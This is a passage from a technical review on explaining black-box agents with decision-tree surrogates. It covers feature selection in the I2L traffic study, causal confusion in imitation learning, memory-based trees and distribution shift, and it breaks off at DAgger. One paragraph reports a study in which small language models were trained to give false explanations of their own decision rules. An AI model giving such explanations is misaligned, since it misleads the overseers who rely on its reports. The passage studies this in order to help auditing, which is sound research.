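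Pruning matters more with a large set of candidate features than with a handful, because CART has more chances to find a useless feature that happens to fit. Suppose a node near the bottom of the tree has ten rows, five with braking and five with acceleration. A feature unrelated to the controller puts these rows in random order. Two of the 252 possible orders of the actions separate braking from acceleration perfectly, a chance of 0.8%. One of the controllers in the traffic study uses six of the 308 features. If the other 302 were unrelated to the controller and to each other, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one of them separated the ten rows perfectly. Features computed from the same traffic are related, so the real chance is probably lower, but an unpruned tree is still likely to include features that the controller never uses.

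Bewley and colleagues set out to choose the features, φ′, and the tree, π′, together to minimize the total penalty for wrong predictions. The set φ′ can contain any features that the operations can build within the depth limit, and π′ can be any decision tree that a person could understand.

If the tree can be any size, the total penalty on the recorded data can be zero, because the unpruned tree has only pure leaves. It is harder to keep the penalty low with a tree and a set of features small enough to understand. An exact method would have to find the best small tree for each possible set of features and compare the results. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose just six features from 308, and finding the best tree for even one set can be slow.

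I2L makes the choices one at a time instead of searching over them jointly, so its solution to the joint problem is only approximate. CART's greedy search can miss two features that are useful only together, and pruning can't add a feature that CART didn't select.

The procedure also doesn't directly favor trees that use few features. Cost-complexity pruning penalizes the number of leaves, so a ten-leaf tree gets the same penalty whether its nine tests use nine features or two. It doesn't penalize complicated features either. CART treats the car's speed, which takes one operation, the same as a comparison that takes six levels, so it selects the complicated feature if that feature separates the rows slightly better by chance.

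In planning research, *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021) searches for features and a policy jointly by encoding the whole problem as a large logical formula. Each candidate feature has a true-or-false variable that determines whether the policy can use it, and each possible move between states has one that determines whether the move is good. A solver then looks for values that solve all the training puzzles while minimizing the total complexity of the chosen features.

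Bonet and Geffner explain that this approach is complete, meaning it will find a policy that solves the training puzzles if the candidate features allow one. But it can handle only a few hundred states and features. In their newer method, a planning program first finds good moves, and a different algorithm then chooses features that distinguish them from bad moves. This method can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features, but it can fail to find a policy even when one exists.

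I2L makes a similar trade, because the traffic table has far more rows than the joint search could handle. However, Bonet and Geffner can check whether a policy reaches the goal in their training puzzles. An observer who wants to know which features a controller uses has no equivalent check, because a tree that predicts the controller's actions correctly may still use different features.

### The traffic experiment

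Bewley and colleagues ran simulations on five tracks, each with 11 vehicles that had to follow the track without colliding. All the vehicles in a simulation used the same controller, so the researchers could learn from all of them. After rebalancing the data so that common actions wouldn't dominate, they had 125,000 rows with 308 features each.

They wrote two controllers for the trees to copy. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves. It used six features, including the vehicle's speed, its distance to the next junction, and its separation and speed relative to other vehicles approaching that junction. All six were among the 308 candidates, so a tree could in principle copy this controller exactly.

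The other controller kept some of the same logic but took more nearby vehicles into account. It also used proportional feedback, adjusting its actions in proportion to an error. For example, such a controller might brake twice as hard when the gap ahead is 10 metres too short as when it is 5 metres too short. No finite tree can copy this controller exactly.

For each controller, the researchers tested the unpruned tree and five pruned versions, numbered from level 1, the largest, to level 5, the smallest. They compared these trees with four baselines:

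- **True features.** This tree could use only the six features of the 39-leaf controller, so it didn't have to find them among 308.
- **Naive features.** This tree used the distance, direction, heading and a velocity component of nearby vehicles, measured from the car's point of view. Bewley and colleagues chose these as features that someone without knowledge of the task might think useful.
- **Smallest track.** This tree learned only from data recorded on the smallest of the five tracks.
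- **Largest track.** This tree learned only from data recorded on the largest track.

For each baseline, they used the pruned tree that agreed best with the controller on a validation set held back from training.

Bewley and colleagues then measured agreement on separate test data. For both controllers, average agreement was above 90% for the smallest trees and above 95% for the next size up. Trees for the feedback controller never exceeded about 97.5%, which they attribute to that controller not being a decision tree. Bewley (2020) later reported in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that the largest trees in the study reached more than 99.9%, which must refer to the 39-leaf controller.

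The tree with the true features did slightly better than the one that had to choose among 308 features, but for both controllers the difference was less than 0.25 percentage points down to pruning level 2. The naive features gave lower agreement. The tree trained on the largest track did well on the other tracks, while the one trained on the smallest did poorly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the smallest track didn't produce enough different arrangements of vehicles to show everything the controllers do.

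The researchers also used the trees to drive in 100 episodes of up to 1,000 time steps, counting a failure whenever vehicles collided or traffic came to a standstill. Down to pruning level 4, trees copying the 39-leaf controller failed once or twice on average, compared with three or four times for trees copying the feedback controller.

These numbers are low given how often the smaller trees disagreed with the controllers. If a tree with 95% agreement disagreed as often while driving as it did on the test data, it would choose differently from the controller about 50 times per vehicle in a 1,000-step episode. Most of those differences must have been harmless or offset by later actions.

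The tree with the true features drove no better than trees with automatically selected features. Neither trees with the naive features nor trees trained on data from the smallest track drove acceptably.

Bewley reports that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees. The original paper suggests that trees with fewer leaves may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. The difference could also be due to chance. If one tree averaged one failure per 100 episodes and another averaged two, the totals over five tracks would be 5 and 10, and two equally safe trees could easily differ by that much.

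Bewley criticises his own study for not being clear about its purpose. He and his colleagues trained the trees to match the controllers but then judged the trees partly by how well they drove. They reported driving results for the trees and the baselines but not for the original controllers, so the results don't show how the trees' safety compared with the controllers'.

### How much the traffic test establishes

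The results show that CART can choose among hundreds of generated features and predict a controller's actions almost as well as it can with six features that a researcher already knows are relevant. This is useful because researchers often have to guess the features by hand otherwise. But the test was easier than studying an unknown agent would be.

Bewley and colleagues chose the eight operations so that they could generate all six features of the 39-leaf controller. An observer who hasn't seen the controller's code can't choose operations this way. Suppose a controller brakes when another vehicle will reach the junction within three seconds. The arrival time is distance divided by speed, and none of the eight operations divides. CART would have to approximate the rule with many separate tests of distance and speed, and nothing in the resulting tree would show that a simple feature was missing.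 Adding multiplication and division would make this feature available but would also create many more candidates, most of them irrelevant.

The naive features are a weak comparison for a related reason. They contain no information about junctions, which both controllers have to deal with. The poor result shows that leaving out essential information does great harm, but it doesn't show that I2L chooses better features than a sensible person would. Anyone who had watched the traffic for a few minutes would probably include the distance to the next junction. A tree trained on the raw positions and speeds, together with the positions of the junctions, would have been a more informative baseline because it would have had the same information as I2L without the generated features.

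The paper reports how many features each tree uses and how well it predicts actions, but the text doesn't say how many true features the trees recovered. Bewley and colleagues could have counted these for the 39-leaf controller, which uses six features. Suppose a pruned tree tests ten features, including five of those six. It includes 83% of the true features, but half of the features it tests are wrong. Another tree could predict actions equally well with only two of the six, because a correlated feature can stand in for the right one.

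The feedback controller shows that a tree can agree closely with a controller while using the wrong features. The feedback controller takes account of more vehicles than the six features of the 39-leaf controller describe. Yet a tree restricted to those six features predicted its actions at least as well as trees that could choose from all 308. An observer who saw only the agreement might wrongly conclude that the controller used only those six features. The extra vehicles may have made little difference on these five tracks. The paper attributes the 97.5% ceiling to the shape of the controller's rule, but some of the remaining error could also come from information that the 308 features don't capture.

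Both controllers were also handwritten, and policies that neural networks learn can be much harder to describe with a tree. Ringer and Tokic copied a network for the valley-climbing car, whose state is just two numbers, position and velocity. The unpruned tree grew to as many as 340 leaves, and no larger even when the limit was 2,048.

I2L's definition of the representation also becomes less useful in large trees, because it counts every feature that a tree tests even once. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees are built from 50 candidate features and have about 1,800 tests, or 4,200 when the depth limit is 20. Nearly all 50 features could therefore qualify, and the observer would learn little from the list.

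Farooq and Iqbal instead report how often their trees test each feature. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the tests, the number of communication links for 12% and the distance to the boundary for 9%. These frequencies are a starting point for judging which features matter, but they count every test equally, even though the root test applies to every state and a test near the bottom may apply to only a handful. Weighting each test by the number of states that reach it would be better.

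In 2020, Bewley and colleagues wrote that they were already applying I2L to a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Bewley's later work was still based on trees, but used them to model an agent's expected rewards and changes in its surroundings, as well as its actions. In his January 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, he writes that the remaining work includes developing tree-learning algorithms that are more scalable and closer to optimal, and testing thoroughly with users in real settings.

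### Supplying one well-chosen feature

An observer who understands the physics of a task may not need to generate hundreds of candidate features. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project from July 2026, Shaker Al-Tamari and Waled Kadour add a single feature by hand. Their network balances a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle θ, and the pole's angular velocity ω (how fast it is tipping).

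The added feature, which they call pole urgency, is

θ + K_d · ω,

where K_d is a constant that sets the importance of the pole's movement relative to its angle. It's roughly the angle the pole will have K_d seconds from now if it keeps moving at the same speed. Suppose K_d is 0.5. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right but is swinging left at 0.3 radians per second, the urgency is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. The pole is about to pass upright and lean left, so a controller should already be preparing to stop it from falling that way. The angle alone would suggest the opposite.

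Engineers have long used this combination in proportional-derivative controllers, which respond to an error and to how fast the error is changing. In a plot of angle against angular velocity, a threshold on urgency is a diagonal line, which the tree can represent with one test. Al-Tamari and Kadour say that this let them limit the tree to a depth of seven, which allows at most 128 leaves.

A network that balances the pole well rarely lets it come close to falling, so an ordinary recording would contain few examples of recovery. The researchers added random noise to the network's actions while recording, which pushed the pole into more dangerous positions. They also emphasized the start of each episode, before the pole had settled.

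The finished tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 time steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect score. However, its rapid changes in force could wear out a real machine. A map of the tree's decisions shows diagonal boundaries, which the researchers attribute to pole urgency, although they also say angular velocity takes priority in the tree.

This is weak evidence that the urgency feature was necessary. Al-Tamari and Kadour don't compare their tree with one trained without the feature, so a tree of the same depth might have succeeded with the original four numbers. They give neither the value of K_d nor the number of leaves. They also report that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but an episode ends when the angle exceeds about 0.21 radians. If the pole had swung that far, the tree would have failed every episode. They claim that the swinging mathematically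 proves that the system is stable, but 50 successful simulations can't prove that.

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that converts existing controllers into decision trees. In its cruise-control example, the controller must never let a car hit the one in front, and it should also keep the gap small. The controller starts as a table of about 300,000 lines listing which actions are allowed for each combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them.

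A standard tree-growing method turned this table into a tree of 987 nodes. Ashok and colleagues needed only 11 nodes when they used tests based on the equations of motion. Such tests can use physically meaningful quantities such as stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) for a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b. A tree that can compare the gap with this distance needs one test where a tree limited to speeds and gaps would need many. The smaller tree was clear enough that the researchers found a bug in the original model.

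The program could also reduce the tree to three nodes by keeping only one allowed action wherever the table offered a choice. That tree was safe, but it slowed the car to its minimum speed and did nothing to keep it close to the car in front. The 11-node tree is better because it keeps all the original controller's choices.

Unlike an observer of a black-box agent, Ashok and colleagues started with the complete controller, so they could check that the tree reproduced it exactly. Their example shows how much the right features can shrink a tree, but not how to find those features from a limited record of behaviour. Their program relies on an engineer to find them, who can suggest formulas, look at the resulting tree, and rebuild parts of it with different tests.

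ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, can automate some of this work by searching for useful weighted sums of the state variables. Pole urgency is a weighted sum of angle and angular velocity, so ORCAID could in principle find both the combination and its weights without anyone choosing K_d.

ORCAID's features are still only weighted sums, so it couldn't produce the stopping distance v²/(2b) unless someone added the square of the speed to the state. It couldn't produce "the next vehicle behind the junction" either, because that requires a lookup like those in I2L. A weighted sum can also be hard to interpret when a search has chosen the weights. An engineer will recognise an angle plus a multiple of its rate of change, but might not understand a sum that also includes small multiples of the cart's position and velocity. Ashok and colleagues raise this concern about automatically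 chosen weights, and it's one reason they let engineers supply their own formulas.

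## Whether the selected features are the ones the agent uses

A tree can copy every recorded action and still test the wrong features. Suppose a controller divides distance by speed and brakes whenever the car is under 2 seconds from a junction. If every car in the recording travels at 10 m/s, 2 seconds is always 20 metres, so the test "distance under 20 m" predicts every recorded action.

When a car approaches at 20 m/s, the controller starts braking 40 metres from the junction. The tree predicts braking only at 20 metres, so a car under its control would brake one second too late. At 5 m/s, the car would brake too early, 4 seconds before the junction instead of 2.

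Adding d/v to the candidate features wouldn't solve the problem. In this recording the tests "d < 20" and "d/v < 2" divide the rows identically, so they lower the impurity by the same amount and CART's splitting criterion ranks them equally. A million more rows at 10 m/s wouldn't break the tie. The tree would also agree with the agent on 100% of test data from the same road, so that data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

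A few faster cars would break the tie if d/v is among the candidate features, but may not help much otherwise. Suppose 25 rows out of 10,000 come from cars travelling at 20 m/s that are between 20 and 40 metres from the junction. To predict those rows correctly without d/v, the tree needs one more test on speed and one more on distance, which add two leaves and remove 25 errors. This lowers the error rate by 0.00125 per added leaf, so cost-complexity pruning removes both tests once α exceeds that value.

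### Features that never disagree and features that haven't yet

Some ambiguity would survive any amount of data. Let g be any function with an inverse, g⁻¹. If the agent uses the representation φ and the policy π, an observer could propose φ′(s) = g(φ(s)) and π′(x) = π(g⁻¹(x)) instead. Then

π′(φ′(s)) = π(g⁻¹(g(φ(s)))) = π(φ(s))

in every possible state. For example, a controller that tests whether d/v is below 2 and one that tests whether v/d is above 0.5 always brake together. This does little harm to someone who wants to predict the controller, because the wrong guess never gives a wrong prediction.

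The rule "distance under 20 m" is more dangerous because it matches the controller only in the recorded states, and one car at 20 m/s is enough to refute it. An observer therefore needs to know which other features would have fitted the record equally well, and whether rules based on them could ever predict different actions.

The maize tree of Kohler and colleagues reproduces the expert's schedule perfectly, but with the wrong features. Each of its five tests compares nitrogen with the number of days since sowing, the grain weight, the growth stage or the biomass, whereas the expert follows a calendar. An agronomist confirmed that the important features made agricultural sense. They may well be worth considering when fertilising maize, but a specialist's approval is weak evidence of which features an agent uses.

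### What the form of the tree favours

CART scores each feature by how well a single threshold on it separates the actions. If the agent's rule needs two thresholds, CART can therefore select a feature the agent doesn't use over one it does.

Suppose a controller brakes only when the other vehicle is between 10 and 30 metres from the junction. A closer vehicle will clear the junction first, and there is plenty of time if the vehicle is farther away. Of 100 recorded rows, 25 have the other vehicle under 10 metres from the junction, 50 have it between 10 and 30 metres, and 25 have it over 30 metres. The controller brakes in half the rows, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. The best single threshold on this distance lowers the impurity by 0.167.

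The car's own speed has no effect on this controller. But a car that has been braking is usually slow, so suppose the test "speed under 8 m/s" matches the action in 80% of rows on each side. This test lowers the impurity by 0.18, and CART puts it at the root. Two tests on the distance to the other vehicle would have predicted every action with three leaves. With speed at the root, the tree needs both distance tests on each side, which makes six leaves. Pruning then removes the distance tests first, because the speed test reduces errors more, so the smallest tree that still has a test uses only speed.

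Kohler and colleagues found something similar in the game Tennis, where their trees had failed to match the neural network. They split the game by hand according to which player was higher on the screen, and fitted a 32-node tree to each part. The combination did better than a single tree of 32 or 64 nodes. CART could already test this comparison, so a person had chosen a better first test than its greedy search did.

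In the feature list that Bewley and colleagues extract, a feature that affects only 20 of the 125,000 training rows would count as much as the feature at the root. Weighting features by the number of rows they affect corrects this, but a rarely used feature can still matter. Kohler and colleagues' tree for Pong uses the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. In ordinary play the opponent follows the ball, so their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated. Earlier researchers had made a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and many trained policies did badly in it. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in their tree, it played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse in the altered one.

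That edit makes the tree play better, but whether it makes the tree a better explanation depends on the network. If the network follows the opponent, the original test described it correctly and the edited tree hides a fault in the network. If the network follows the ball, CART merely picked the wrong one of two nearly identical columns. Running the network in the altered game can show which it follows, while inspecting the tree can't.

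### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Many features correlate with an agent's actions because the actions produce them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the network with the covered dashboard drives well, but the first fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

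They call this causal misidentification. The light is a nuisance variable, a part of the state that correlates with the driver's actions but doesn't influence them. The correlation holds while the human drives, so a test on held-out recordings won't reveal the error. Once the imitator takes control, its own actions determine which states arise, so the correlation no longer holds.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the state in five tasks: a car that must climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a number on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this addition. All the networks had almost no error on held-out expert data. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those that could see the previous action needed far more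 demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse than the other networks even though they predicted the held-out actions better.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier simulated-driving study by Wang and others, in which some networks received the car's recent path as well as the current view.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
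|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The history contained useful information, such as how fast the car was going. It also revealed what the driver had just done.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focus on this copying of previous actions in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They describe a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light changes, but if it controlled the waiting car, the car would never set off.

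To test whether real imitators do this, they trained networks on pairs of consecutive observations from six simulated robots, then tried to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. The mean squared error of the predictions was about 3 times lower for the running robot HalfCheetah and nearly 40 times lower for Humanoid. Imitators whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

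All these imitators were neural networks, but CART also selects inputs by their association with the action, so it should be at least as vulnerable. Suppose a controller brakes half the time, in stretches that average 20 time steps. Its action then matches its previous action about 95% of the time. A test on the previous action lowers Gini impurity by 0.405, while a test on distance that matched the action 85% of the time would lower it by only 0.245. CART therefore puts the previous action at the root, and heavy pruning leaves only that test. The resulting tree agrees with the controller 95% of the time but doesn't show why the controller starts to brake.

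### Which remedies an observer can use

De Haan and colleagues note that inferring causes from observation alone is impossible in general. Their remedy begins by training one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a hypothesis about which of them the expert uses. They then search for the right subset in one of two ways.

If they can query the expert, they find states where the subsets lead to different actions and ask what the expert would do there. In the junction example, one query about a car at 20 m/s and 30 metres would separate the two hypotheses, because "d < 20" predicts no braking and "d/v < 2" predicts braking. For the valley car and the hopping robot, their method found the true causes and needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert to label states the imitator reaches.

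When de Haan and colleagues can't query the expert, they run the imitators and compare returns, because a subset that includes a harmful nuisance variable should get a lower return. This method also found the true causes in both tasks within tens of episodes, and in Pong it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number on the screen. Querying the expert didn't help on the Atari games, which they attribute to the weak connection between agreeing with the expert and scoring well.

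For explaining a black-box agent, though, agreement with the agent's actions is a better guide than returns. Comparing returns finds the inputs that a good player should use, and the expert uses those inputs only if it plays well for good reasons. If a Pong network follows the opponent, comparing returns could lead an auditor to conclude that the network doesn't have the fault they are looking for.

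*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither queries nor rewards but requires control over how each run starts. The researchers start the system in random states and record what the expert does. For each feature, they check whether any variable in the starting state is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to an action within the next few steps. If none is, they remove the feature.

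They tested this on a pole-balancing task where a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the previous action. At the start of a run, the square's colour had almost no relation to the randomly chosen position of the cart and pole, so the method removed it. The imitator did nearly as well as one trained on images with the square covered by hand. On a two-jointed robot arm, the method's imitator did much better than an ordinary one but not as well as one trained with the square covered by hand.

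Under its assumptions and with unlimited data, the method never removes a feature that the expert uses, but it may keep features that the expert doesn't use. For example, it would keep both d and d/v, because both depend on where the car starts and are related to braking. The random starts would still help, because they would include cars at many speeds, and a tree grown on those runs would favour d/v. One assumption is a problem for auditors. The expert must respond only to information derived from the system's underlying state, so using the method means assuming that the expert isn't watching the brake light.

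Another approach is to have the demonstrator explain their actions. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people teach a robot arm to pick up a cup. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the robot may learn to reach next to the bowl. The teachers therefore attach markers to the objects that matter and describe what they are doing. Dai and colleagues report that the robot learned from fewer demonstrations and in less total time. This approach doesn't work for a manufacturer's secret controller, which provides no such markers or descriptions.

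| Remedy | What it requires | Can a passive observer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query the agent where hypotheses disagree | Query access | No |
| Run imitators and compare returns | Control of the system and a measure of return | No |
| Vary the starting states | Control over how each run begins | Only if starts already vary widely |
| Have the demonstrator mark what matters | A cooperative demonstrator | No |
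| Remove a known nuisance variable | Knowing which variable it is | Yes |
| Hide random inputs during training | Only the recording | Yes |

Wen and colleagues' remedy targets a known nuisance variable, the previous action. A second network tries to recover that action from the imitator's internal features, and training penalises the imitator when the second network succeeds. Because the previous action is related to the next one, removing all trace of it would make the imitator worse. They therefore also give the second network the next action, so the penalty covers only information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. A cruder option when growing a tree is to leave the previous action out of the table. That would be a mistake if the agent does use its last action, as a thermostat does when it keeps heating until the room is slightly too warm.

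Hiding random inputs requires no such knowledge, but de Haan and colleagues found that it worked much less well than their interventions. Among the Atari games, it helped only in UpNDown.

A roadside observer can still look for natural experiments. Therneau and Atkinson's RPART software prints the runner-up tests at each node as well as the winning one. If "d < 20" and "d/v < 2" are tied, the observer can search the record for fast or slow cars, or keep filming until some pass.

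### Screens and learned features

The traffic observer begins with positions and speeds, but an agent that plays a video game may receive only pixels, and a test such as "pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" does not explain the agent's behavior. INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, takes its inputs from OCAtari, a program that reads the console's memory and lists the coordinates of the objects on the screen. INTERPRETER removes features that stay constant, including the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo and the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong.

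Removing features that stay constant in the recording doesn't lower agreement on the recorded states, because those features can't separate any rows. But it hides any influence they have on the agent, as happened with speed at the junction.

Objects missing from the list are a bigger problem. In the submarine game Seaquest, the player has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list omits the oxygen bar, the tree can't base decisions on it. If the target network sees the whole screen, the tree would have to predict surfacing from whatever else tends to change at the same time. Some object detectors also treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although a player needs them to get through the maze.

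When a tree's features describe the right objects, a reader can spot what the policy lacks. The Seaquest manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies, and neither the network nor the tree learned to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the 32-node tree to make the submarine go up whenever it carries a diver. The edited tree rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of games, compared with 18.6% for the original agent.

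Qian and colleagues give their trees 16 unnamed numbers computed from four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The encoder that produces them is part of the same type of network as the agent's, so the numbers may be closer to the agent's real representation than any list of objects would be. Qian and colleagues also calculate how much each number contributes to each decision, which ranks the features but doesn't show what they mean. A multimodal language model then explains the trees in ordinary language, but what it writes about the game could come more from its training than from the trees.

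One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout its recording. A tree with no tests would copy it perfectly, and the recording contains no information about how the agent represents the game state.

Changing a learned number and looking at the result sometimes shows what the number means. De Haan and colleagues trained a network to compress game screens into 30 or 50 numbers and rebuild the screens from them. When they randomised the numbers their method had classed as nuisances in Pong, the ball and paddles stayed in place and only the printed digit changed.

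This works best when each number describes one thing. De Haan and colleagues took the three state numbers of the valley-car task, one of which was the previous action, and mixed them with a random rotation. The mixed numbers contain the same information as the originals, but after a fixed number of queries the imitator scored −165 with them, compared with −140 with the originals, because each mixed number contained both a cause and a nuisance. A tree trained on mixed features would also have difficulty separating the two, as would a person reading the tree.

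### Agents that remember

A doctor deciding whether to order a scan considers earlier visits as well as today's results. I2L does not account for earlier visits, because it assumes that the agent's features depend only on the current state. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) models such decisions with a tree that carries information from one visit to the next.

At visit t, the tree receives the new observations z_t and a short list of numbers h_t that summarises the past. Each leaf gives the probability of each action, a prediction of the patient's next observations, and a new summary h_{t+1}, which the same tree uses at the next visit. During training, the tests are soft, and the tree grows by splitting one leaf at a time, keeping a split only if it improves predictions on validation data. For display, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight in each test, which turns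 the test into a threshold on one feature.

The first experiment with POETREE used 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor followed a known rule to treat anyone with a positive test at any of the last three visits. The data also included ten irrelevant measurements. POETREE's predictions had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case where the doctor treated above one where the doctor didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A tree that saw only the current visit couldn't represent this rule, because the rule also depends on earlier test results.

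Real doctors were much harder to predict.

| Model | Alzheimer's scans (1,625 patients) | Antibiotics in intensive care (4,222 patients) | Clinicians' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 | 9.3 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Neural network with history | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

Five practising UK clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions. They found the tree without history easiest to understand, although it predicted the doctors' actions little or no better than chance, so the ratings don't measure whether a model is right.

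POETREE's results suggest that the doctors relied on patients' histories, or on something those histories reveal. In the Alzheimer's data, the tree predicts no more scans for a patient with severe dementia and a shrunken hippocampus, because the diagnosis is already clear. For a patient with milder symptoms, it predicts another scan to follow the disease. Pace and colleagues point out that published guidelines give similar advice.

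The tree's summary of the past raises the same difficulty as the 16 numbers from the Atari screens, because training determines its contents and nobody labels them. The tree may also copy the doctor's last action, which it can see because one of the observations is the outcome of the previous visit's scan, including whether there was one. Experimenting on patients would be unethical, so Pace and colleagues work only from existing records, and this rules out most remedies for causal misidentification.

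They also use the tree to look for unusual decisions. At 8.4% of visits, the tree gave at least a 90% probability to a scan that the doctor didn't order. Some of those may be oversights. But a doctor can also learn things from a conversation that are never recorded, and a model with an AUROC of 0.62 is missing much of what determines the decision.

### Agents built on language models

Trees are the most common surrogate in reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 17 works that use them. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that fits a tree to the recorded actions of an agent built on a language model, though such work may exist.

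*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the selected features are the ones the agent uses. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow a different hidden decision tree. Each model reads a description with ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no. Its tree uses one to four of the fields. An observer sees the answers to ten random descriptions and must predict the answers to others. Because the researchers chose the trees, they could check directly whether the observer had found the right fields, which the traffic study did not measure.

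One of their observers samples many decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. The field score below is 100% only if an observer names all the deciding fields and no others.

| Fields in the hidden rule | Accuracy of the tree vote | Field score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 45.0% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50% to 60%, so the vote is nearly useless for rules with four fields. Ten examples are very few for such a rule, which can contain 15 tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the observer choose its questions, because random questions often miss the informative branches.

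They also tried a method that uses the model's internals to trace which inputs affect the answer. Averaged over the four rule sizes, it was only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the tree vote, but its field score was 10.4 points higher. Two methods can therefore predict an agent almost equally well but differ much more in how well they identify the features it uses.

Unlike most controllers, a language model can also explain its decisions. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to describe the rule they used and others to describe a false rule based on unrelated fields. An observer reached 81.8% accuracy when it read true explanations and 73.1% when it read false ones, slightly below the 75.0% it would have reached by ignoring the explanations. These rules are much simpler than a working agent's behaviour, because each model makes a single decision from labelled fields and the correct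 rule is a small decision tree.

In other recent work, a language model helps write or explain the tree. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a language model write a tree that predicts what a human partner will do and then chooses an action. A second step turns the tree into code. The tree is the policy, so there is no separate agent whose features it might misidentify. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree to an agent's policy and bases plain-language explanations on it.

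A surrogate for an agent that reads text would also need candidate features. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) grows trees whose tests are plain-language questions, and uses impurity and feedback from a language model to improve the wording. These trees classify texts and don't model agents, but a question such as "Does the message ask for a password?" could also serve as a feature in a surrogate. Such a tree would be easy to read, but a language model has to answer each question, so understanding the agent would require trusting a second black box.

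## Collecting training data by watching or by querying the agent

An agent's recorded trajectories contain only states that the agent reaches. Suppose the controller near the junction always brakes early, so that no recorded car is within 10 metres of an occupied junction at more than 3 m/s. A tree copies this controller well, but on one approach it brakes a moment too late, leaving the car 8 metres from the occupied junction at 7 m/s. No recorded state resembles this one. The tree still sorts it into some leaf, perhaps one for slow cars near an empty junction, whose action is to hold speed. Half a second later the car is in a state even less like the recorded ones.

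Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and those the surrogate reaches when it acts. A test on held-out recordings can't reveal it, because those recordings also come from the agent. Many studies still collect data only by watching. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, fitted each drone's tree to 100,000 recorded state-action pairs and measured agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs, although they had the networks and could have queried them.

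### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound on the damage. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the surrogate π′ disagrees with the agent π in a share ε of the states that the agent visits, then

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

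One factor of T arises because the surrogate has T chances to make its first error, and the other because that error may lead to a state from which the surrogate never recovers, so that it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with at most 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

For some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T, but for many it grows more slowly. With 95% agreement over 1,000 steps, the bound is 50,000, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 1,000. Bewley and colleagues trained their traffic trees only on recordings, and the trees agreed with the agent about that often, yet they rarely failed.

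More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human expert's laps to train a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. It kept falling off however many laps the controller learned from, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck against one.

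### DAgger: labelling the states the surrogate reaches

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

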